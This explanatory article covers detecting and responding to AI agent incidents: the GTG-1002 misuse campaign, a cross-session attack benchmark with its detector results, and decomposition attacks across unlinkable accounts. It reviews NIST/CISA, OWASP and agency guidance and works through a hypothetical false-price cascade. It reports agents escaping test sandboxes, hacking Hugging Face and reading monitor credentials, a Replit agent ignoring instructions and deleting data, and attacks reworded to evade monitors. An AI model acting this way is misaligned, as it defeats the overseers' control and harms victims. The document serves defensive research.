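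Over the next ten days, the company investigated, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers and began building earlier warnings for autonomous attacks. The bans cut the hackers off from Claude but could not remove intruders from networks the group had already entered. There was also evidence that the group had handed network access to other teams. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

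Anthropic has not published what the victims' security tools recorded. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that the report gave defenders no clues to search for. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared such clues privately. If Beaumont is right about the techniques, the victims could have detected the break-ins without seeing any prompts, as Hugging Face did in 2026.

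### A benchmark for cross-session attacks

GTG-1002 is one case with few published details about detection. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares several detectors on the same artificial attacks. In one type of attack, an agent summarises a file containing a secret, then sends the summary outside the company in a later session.

The benchmark has 54 scenarios, each a series of sessions with an agent that has a written policy, such as a customer-support agent that must never share credentials. Of these, 26 mix normal sessions with attacks, which together cover 26 types. Another 14 contain only ordinary work, and the last 14 contain harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of approvals followed by one more request.

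The benchmark has two versions. In the original, every attack has at least one session that looks suspicious by itself. For the second, a language model reworded the suspicious sessions to look like authorised work. In 12 of the reworded attacks, a detector that read each session alone flagged none of them.

Azarafrooz tested three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- The single-session detector reads each session separately and raises an alarm if any of them breaks the policy.
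- The full-log detector reads every message from all the sessions in order.
- The shortlist detector reads only the messages that differ most from the agent's normal work. The paper calls this a "coreset memory reader".

The shortlist detector is the paper's proposed algorithm. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the agent's policy and writes example sentences that comply with it. Another model converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
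2. The algorithm converts each incoming message into an embedding *x* and gives it a surprise score, s(x) = ½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ). Here μ is the average of the compliant examples and Σ describes how they vary. A message scores high if it differs from the examples in ways that they seldom differ from one another.
3. The message's weight is w = max(0, s − τ). The threshold τ comes from the 90th percentile of the compliant examples. The algorithm drops any message with a weight of zero.
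4. The shortlist holds 50 entries. If it overflows, the algorithm merges the two entries with the smallest squared distance divided by combined weight. It adds their weights and shows the text of the heavier one.
5. Claude reads the shortlist, heaviest entries first, and decides whether the messages form an attack.

The results were:

| Detector | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
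|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Shortlist | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The single-session detector was bound to do worse on the reworded attacks, because the rewording model kept revising them until that detector missed them. More surprisingly, the full-log detector also lost ten attacks, even though it could read everything. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, in which a few strange requests go unnoticed among many that look authorised.

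The shortlist detector did best overall, but its advantage over the full-log detector came mostly from attacks that contained a suspicious session. It caught 13 of those 14, while the full-log detector caught eight. Of the 12 attacks with no suspicious session, it caught six and the full-log detector caught five, which is little evidence that it is better at recognizing an attack made up of harmless-looking pieces. This fits its design, since a message that closely resembles normal work never reaches the shortlist. Five attacks escaped all three detectors.

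The attack scenarios were also too short to test the shortlist's 50-entry limit. They contained only 22 to 40 messages, so the algorithm never had to merge anything. The improvement must have come from dropping ordinary messages, reordering messages, or the different instructions Claude received with the shortlist. Azarafrooz leaves open how much the instructions contributed, and says the samples are too small for more than a rough indication.

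In all 54 scenarios, the log fit within the one million tokens that the full-log detector's model can read at once. The longest log took up 14.8% of that limit. If a log exceeded the limit, the operator would have to cut it and would probably drop the oldest messages, which may include the start of a slow attack.

At the benchmark's average of about 2,500 tokens of logs per session, though, a large company with 10,000 sessions a day would reach the limit in about an hour. The company could run the detector on one account or one hour of logs at a time, but the first and last steps of an attack might then fall in different batches.

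### Why prompts may reveal more than logs

Azarafrooz also gives a theoretical reason to monitor prompts. A SIEM mostly receives records of events that happen after the agent has read its prompt, such as a file being opened. According to Azarafrooz, these records can't reveal more about an attacker's goal than the prompt does.

It relies on mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For a goal G and some evidence Y, the mutual information is:

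I(G; Y) = H(G) − H(G | Y)

H(G) is the uncertainty about the goal before anyone sees the evidence, and H(G | Y) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. Both are measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

Suppose the support agent can read a private key, and half of the requests to use the key come from a thief and half from an engineer testing a connection. Before seeing any evidence, an analyst has one bit of uncertainty about each request's purpose. If the prompt always states the true purpose, reading it removes all the uncertainty, so the prompt provides one bit of information.

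Now suppose the analyst has only a log showing whether the agent contacted a new address. The agent does so in 80% of thefts and 20% of tests. An analyst who assumes that a new address means theft will be right 80% of the time, but 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain, so the log provides only 0.28 bits of information. If new addresses were equally common in thefts and tests, the log would provide none.

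The argument has four steps:

1. An attacker's goal, G, determines the prompt, P.
2. The prompt determines what the agent does, E, and those actions produce the log, L. This gives a chain, G → P → E → L.
3. Information can disappear at each link. The agent may refuse part of the request, for example, or a tool may record a file's name but not why the agent opened it.
4. If each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies. It states that processing cannot add information about the original goal:

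I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L)

In the example, no SIEM rule could extract more than 0.28 bits from the log. Prompts also arrive before the agent acts, which gives defenders more time. Defenders gain less time when an attack is spread over many sessions, because a detector has to wait for enough prompts to show a pattern.

### Weaknesses in the argument

The inequality concerns how much information exists, which may be more than a detector can use. In the benchmark, the shortlist is a processed version of the full log, so by the inequality it can't contain more information about the attacker's goal. But Claude caught six more of the reworded attacks when it read the shortlist than when it read the full log.

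Prompts can also mislead a monitor. The GTG-1002 hackers lied to Claude about their purpose, and a monitor reading their prompts would have seen the same lies. Some attacks in the benchmark end with a false claim that everything was an authorised exercise. In others, messages that look harmless separately combine into an instruction to the model reviewing them. Brown and colleagues' monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried to mislead it in similar ways. Attackers can plant text in ordinary logs too, but the system usually fills in fields such as the time and the account.

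Some evidence doesn't pass through the prompt at all. Suppose the thief and the engineer type exactly the same request. The prompt then provides no information about which of them sent it, but a logon record might show that the request came from an unknown computer. The chain no longer describes the situation, because the thief's actions have left evidence by another route. What always holds is:

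I(G; P, L) ≥ I(G; P)

Adding logs to prompts can't reduce the available information and may increase it. The argument therefore supports sending prompts to a SIEM along with other records, but gives no reason to replace the SIEM. Azarafrooz uses SIEM only as an analogy and didn't test one.

The chain also starts with an attacker who puts a goal into a prompt. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working on test tasks that nobody had intended as attacks. A monitor could not have used their original prompts to distinguish them from agents that stayed on task, so it would have needed their later reasoning, messages and tool calls. When an attacker plants an instruction in an email, as in EchoLeak, the attacker's goal is in the material the assistant retrieves and the employee's request is innocent, so a log of user requests alone would miss the goal.

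### Who can see across sessions

No single organisation has all the evidence:

| Organisation | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its own models from many customers | Customers' and victims' internal logs; requests to other providers |
| Company running an agent | Its own system logs, and the agent's prompts and tool calls if it keeps them | The same attacker's requests to other companies' agents |
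| Victim of an outside attack | Activity on its own systems | The attacker's prompts |

In the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic could see only how the hackers used Claude, while the victims could see only what happened on their networks.

A "stateful" defence remembers earlier requests, so a provider can use it to look for patterns across accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) introduced a test for such defences, and Brown and colleagues later built such a defence. In their system, an ordinary monitor first scores each request. The system then groups requests with similar meanings, whichever accounts sent them. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together.

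In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every malicious one, this monitor caught 65.8% of attack campaigns and blocked 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false alarm rate caught 55% of campaigns. This monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. But a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly block 14,700 of them.

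A provider that can't link accounts can't always tell whether harmless requests are part of one attack. Suppose three accounts each ask a harmless question. They may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers into something dangerous. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the provider can't link the accounts and the requests are otherwise identical, no analysis of the requests can distinguish these cases. The paper applies the data processing inequality to a detector that reads prompts. Processing the requests can't reveal who receives the answers, because the requests don't contain that information.

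They illustrate how stopping these attacks affects innocent users with 91 harmful programming tasks, split into 365 harmless-looking pieces. If one innocent user also requests each piece, the provider can't tell that request from the attacker's. To stop every task, the provider has to block at least one piece from each. Even an ideal defender that knew what every piece was for would have to block 91 of the 365 innocent requests, or 25%.

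Sun and colleagues then tested real detectors with 11,393 harmless requests, allowing each detector to block at most 1% of these and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None could reliably stop the attacks within those limits. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) had reported that one of these detectors, a system for anonymous traffic, caught over 76% of malicious aims with a false alarm rate below 0.2%. In the stricter test, it let every attack through when set to meet the limits.

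This result is less discouraging for a company that monitors its own agents. Employees normally sign in under accounts the company controls, so it can link each person's sessions. Linking sessions would still be difficult if an agent serves anonymous users or an intruder uses several stolen accounts.

### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

To detect an attack that lasts six weeks, a company has to keep some record of the first session for six weeks. Keeping prompts for that long may not be lawful. EU data protection law, for example, requires a legal basis for storing personal data and allows storage only for as long as its purpose requires. A contract with a customer may set a shorter limit.

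Storing hashes instead of text wouldn't help much here. Hashes can show whether someone has altered a record, but a reworded request has a completely different hash, so a detector comparing hashes would miss the similarity. Removing names would protect privacy only partly. TwinGate doesn't need the sender's identity, but it compares each request with a history of everyone's requests, which often mention private matters.

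A shortlist reduces how much a company stores, but the detector still has to scan every message to select which ones to keep. The shortlist also contains the messages that least resemble normal work, which might include an attack, or an employee's question to a work assistant about an illness or a dispute with a manager.

Providers could make it harder to use many accounts by requiring proof of identity, charging for new accounts or limiting how many requests each account can make. Sun and colleagues suggest such measures, along with credentials that protect privacy, but acknowledge that they would make services harder to access. Identity checks would also affect people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

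Providers and victims could combine their evidence without exchanging whole conversations. CyberScoop reports that after GTG-1002, Anthropic shared indicators of compromise (clues such as network addresses and file fingerprints) with technology companies and research labs. These indicators reveal much less about ordinary users than prompts would, but a provider can share them only after it has detected an attack.

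## Official and industry guidance on agents that go wrong

Defenders have three main sets of advice on agents that misbehave. The security non-profit OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks, in December 2025. In May 2026, the cyber agencies of five countries issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on how to design, deploy and run agents. In October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and standards institute NIST published practices for handling incidents in which agents break their limits. Companies are not required to follow any of this advice.

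### OWASP's advice on cascades

Cascading failures are item ASI08 on OWASP's list. Sotiropoulos recommends watching any agent for unexpected tool use and new communication partners, in addition to the warning signs described earlier, such as rapid spread and feedback loops.

A SIEM can detect some of these signs by counting. If an agent normally contacts two other agents in ten minutes and suddenly contacts 40, a fixed rule can flag it without interpreting the messages. This requires a log of messages between agents, which many companies don't have. The rule would miss false information that an agent sends only to its usual contacts.

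Several of the recommended measures restrict what agents can do. Rate limits cap how often they act, and segmentation divides them into groups that can't freely reach one another. Like circuit breakers, these measures can slow or confine a fault that nobody has identified. In the earlier spread model without checks, a rate limit that lengthened each step from 30 seconds to five minutes would give staff 55 minutes instead of five and a half before the fault reached 256 agents, though the limit could slow normal work just as much.

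Sotiropoulos also recommends signed messages, logs that record where information came from, and regular tests in which people try to start a cascade. A signature proves who sent a message but not that its contents are true, so an honest agent can sign a false price.

### The five kinds of risk in the May guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies divide the risks of agents into five kinds:

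- **Privilege:** An agent has more access than its task requires, or someone steals or imitates its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** The company sets the system up badly, for example by checking permissions only when the agent starts.
- **Behaviour:** The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a system running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
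- **Structure:** Connections between agents and tools let faults spread, or let an attacker exhaust the system by giving it needless work.
- **Accountability:** Nobody can work out what caused an outcome. Several agents might approve a payment together, each handling only part of the task and leaving only part of the log.

One incident can involve more than one kind of risk. Replit's agent ignored an instruction, which is a behaviour risk, and it could delete the data only because it had write access to the live database, which is a privilege risk.

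Most of the advice is established security practice. The agencies' list of prerequisites includes least privilege, short-lived credentials, supply chain checks and tested response plans, which companies already use for ordinary software. The agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. That review could have stopped the update agent in their scenario from deleting the firewall logs for a malicious insider.

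The agencies' newer recommendations are to flag differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does, compare its current goal with an approved one, and lower its trust score after odd behaviour. They don't name a product that does this reliably. They also acknowledge that current evaluation methods can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible".

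They also recommend that several agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person join them when the stakes are high. If three agents each wrongly approve 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, all three will approve only 0.1%. If they run the same model and make the same mistakes, all three will approve 10%. The experiments on copied cheating and false claims suggest that companies shouldn't assume agents' mistakes are independent, especially when agents can read one another's decisions.

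### The ten October practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), released in October, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. It followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). The US government now prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI.

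| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit the harm and stop unwanted agent activity |
| Recover | 7. Check that containment works, and improve it, before restarting agents |
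| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The practices centre on what NIST, NSA and CISA call a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has set. The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition, and the Replit deletion probably does too. A real attack using EchoLeak would not, because the three bodies count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. Responders therefore need to know where an instruction came from to classify an incident, but EDR and identity logs usually don't record this.

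**Detection.** Practices 3 and 4 call for companies to monitor their agents and to check and protect the monitoring tools themselves. OpenAI's agents read credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, which shows why these tools need protection. The preparation advice is to restrict agents' network access to approved addresses where possible, send necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. A gateway still needs rules that distinguish normal requests from abnormal ones. OpenAI had a package server that was supposed to fetch files from the internet, and its agents used that server to reach the internet.

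Johnson reports that the guidance cautions against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is so much data. A two-million-token transcript is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. People can't review everything, but they can test the monitors, read the cases the monitors flag and check a sample of the rest.

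**Stopping an agent.** To prepare for Practice 6, the three bodies want companies to plan responses to particular scenarios, build systems that can enforce those responses automatically, and have ways to block or terminate agents quickly. Johnson reports that they also want executives to be told the risks and then be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

Executive approval makes sense for a restart, which can usually wait, but a pause is often urgent. OpenAI began stopping runs more than five and a half hours after its July 19 alert and needed days to find and halt all the related models. An automatic pause would give executives time to decide what to do next.

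**Recovery.** Practice 7 addresses a mistake OpenAI made in early July. It resumed hacking evaluations after repairing the package server, and agents were back on the internet within a day. Before restarting, OpenAI should have tested whether agents could still get out or exchange messages another way.

Testers can start with the preparation advice, which recommends finding and restricting ways for agents to persist after a shutdown, communicate without permission, copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. It also recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. If a company discards a server after one task, the next agent can't find messages left on it. Even a thorough test covers only the routes the testers thought of, so the company would still need to monitor the agents after restarting them.

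**Reporting.** Practices 8 to 10 cover reporting to affected parties, government and the public. Companies also need a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. Hugging Face had come across OpenAI's package server in its own investigation, so such a channel might have helped the two companies connect the attack to OpenAI's agents sooner.

Companies are supposed to score the severity of incidents and near-misses, which are events that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. But the three bodies list severity scores as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, companies may rate the same event very differently.

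### A false price passed to three agents

Suppose a company that sells plumbing parts uses four agents. The purchasing agent reads a supplier's price list and enters a valve's price in a shared table as $4.80. The real price is $48. Three other agents use the table:

- The stock agent thinks the valve is a bargain and orders 2,000 instead of the usual 200.
- The quoting agent offers ten valves each to 40 customers, at $7.20 per valve.
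- The budget agent expects lower costs and releases money for other purchases.

Two hours later, an employee notices that the supplier's confirmation is for $96,000 instead of $9,600. If all 40 customers accept their quotes, the company will also lose $16,320, or $40.80 on each of 400 valves.

Every agent used a valid account and contacted only its usual partners, so the identity system and a rule that counts contacts would find nothing unusual. The table below applies the October practices to this incident and shows what a responder might not know.

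| Practice | What ordinary records show | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Monitor activity | The purchasing agent changed a price it had permission to change | Whether the price matched the supplier's list |
| 4. Validate the monitors | The monitoring software was running | Whether it received records from all four agents |
| 5. Collect evidence | The time of the change and the account used | The text the agent read and its reason for choosing $4.80 |
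| 6. Shut down activity | Which accounts the agents use | Which agents had already read or stored the false price |
| 7. Verify containment | The table now contains $48 | Whether $4.80 remains in an agent's memory or plan |
| 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Which emails the quoting agent sent | Which quotes relied on the false price |
| 9 and 10. Notify and share | The known losses and times | Whether this was an error, an attack or a control incident |

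The cause could be a badly scanned price list, which would make this an ordinary error. It could be hidden instructions in the supplier's file to record a lower price, which would be prompt injection. Or the agent may have ignored a company requirement to confirm large price changes with a second source so that it could finish sooner, which could make this a control incident.

All three causes could produce the same line in the database log, but each calls for a different response. After an error, staff should check other prices from the same scan. After prompt injection, they should search other files for similar instructions. If the agent skipped a required check, they should build the check into the program that updates the table, so the agent can't skip it again.

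Stopping the purchasing agent would not stop the other three from using the false price, and correcting the table might not help if they had already copied it. Rejecting a faulty schedule failed for this reason in the smart-home experiment with Airlock. Without a record of what each agent had read, the responder might have to stop all four agents, which would also halt the quoting agent's work on unrelated products.

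Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns about this kind of overreaction. It argues that established response frameworks, such as NIST's general incident response guide, SP 800-61, don't adequately cover cases where nobody can observe an AI system's reasons for acting or control its behaviour. Responders may then not understand how far an incident has spread, and so suspend far more than they need to.

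The company could have prevented most of the harm with a simple rule to hold any price that had changed by more than 50% since the last order until someone confirmed it. This follows advice in the May guidance to check critical outputs against multiple sources. The rule would delay genuine clearance offers, but it would work whether the cause was a bad scan, an attack or a skipped check.

The person confirming the price should see the supplier's original document as well as the agent's summary. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's check of a supplier payment, and the assistant reports that the payment meets company policy. A finance employee trusts the assistant and approves the fraudulent payment.

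### Which measures companies can use now

| What the measure needs | Examples from the guidance |
|---|---|
| Existing tools | Least privilege, short-lived credentials, network restrictions, segmentation, approval for irreversible actions, response drills |
| New records from agents | Tracing an instruction to its source, finding every agent that read a false fact, detecting unusual spread, comparing an agent's plan with its actions |
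| A tool that has passed a realistic test | Trust scores for agents, reliable detection of changed goals, proof that agents can't find another way out |

The measures in the first row still take work. A company has to decide what access each agent needs, and it may have to redesign an old system that gives every program the same broad access. But administrators understand these measures, and the company can test them by checking whether they block a prohibited action.

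For the second row, a company has to collect and link prompts, tool calls and messages. A SIEM can then search for an unusual number of recipients, or list every agent that opened a particular table entry. Some products already collect part of this information, as Uber's ADR does for coding assistants, but they may not cover agents that run on servers or come from other vendors.

The boundary between the second and third rows is uncertain. Airlock could find and restrict agents affected by a faulty schedule, and Xie and colleagues' filter blocked most planted falsehoods. Both are promising, but Airlock was tested on a small smart-home system, and the filter on artificial faults in research frameworks. Neither test shows how many false alarms a company with thousands of varied tasks would get.

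The measures companies can use now mostly limit what an agent can do, while measures for understanding its behaviour mostly need new records or better tests. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, similarly argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind AI's capabilities. Verma's further claim that people can't contain what they can't see is slightly overstated, because a network restriction can block an agent that nobody has noticed. But confirming that containment is complete does require knowing what the agent has reached.

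### Victims of other people's agents

The October practices are mostly for the organisation that controls the agent. Parnes (2026) criticises them in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* for leaving victims dangerously exposed.

The criticism has some merit. A victim can't shut down another company's agent, read its prompts or search its transcripts. Under practice 8, the agent's owner should coordinate with the victim, but the practice is voluntary and the owner first has to know there is a victim. Hugging Face had removed the agents before OpenAI realised they were its own.

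Three days before Parnes's article appeared, CISA published separate advice, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), on defending against attackers who use agents to automate parts of a break-in. The agency had responded to many such incidents at US federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

CISA found that these agents use the same techniques and target the same weaknesses as human attackers, but work faster and on a larger scale. It recommends familiar defences, including fewer systems exposed to the internet, prompt security updates, logins that resist phishing, and least-privilege access. The advice addresses deliberate attacks, but the defences should also work against an agent that has escaped from a test.

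This partly answers the criticism, because potential victims do have official advice on protecting their networks. The advice doesn't help a victim find out whose agent has broken in, or require the owner to stop the agent and hand over its logs. Hugging Face recovered an intruder's logs itself, but few victims can expect to do the same.

### What incident reports should contain

Public records probably cover only a small share of incidents. In their paper on reporting attacks against agents, Pustozerova and colleagues found relatively few documented attacks on working systems. But Johnson reports that many researchers at leading AI companies think hundreds or thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred in the summer of 2026.

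TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported an agent-related incident in the previous 12 months, and 82% had agents in their systems that they hadn't known about. Token Security, a security company, commissioned the survey. An "agent-related incident" might be anything from a deleted test file to a serious theft, so the survey doesn't show how many attacks go unreported, but it suggests that published cases are a poor guide to how often agents cause problems.

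A useful report on the false price would describe the damage and include the supplier's file as the agent received it, the agent's standing instructions, and the tool calls and messages of all four agents. The company would have the file if it followed Pustozerova and colleagues' advice on storing a model's input. The report should also give the times of the first alert and of the action that stopped the orders, so other companies can judge whether their own response would have been fast enough. The public version could leave out customers' names and confidential prices.

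NIST is working on some of the gaps. In May 2026, it held a workshop on managing AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the resulting report in November, lists future work on an update to SP 800-61, evidence collection, information sharing and clearer responsibilities for model developers, deployers and users. Clear responsibilities matter in cases like the false price, where the model's developer might hold records of its output, the software vendor might hold records of the tool calls, and only the company would know which orders were wrong. In December 2025, NIST also released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

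Companies may be slow to adopt any of this. Hengesbaugh (2026), who leads the data and cyber practice at the law firm Baker McKenzie, writes in *Thought for the week* that many organisations have well-tested plans for ransomware and stolen credentials, but few have updated them for AI incidents. The October practices include drills, and a company could base one on the false price. It could give its response team only the logs it currently collects and ask them which agents to stop, which customers to contact and when it would be safe to restart.
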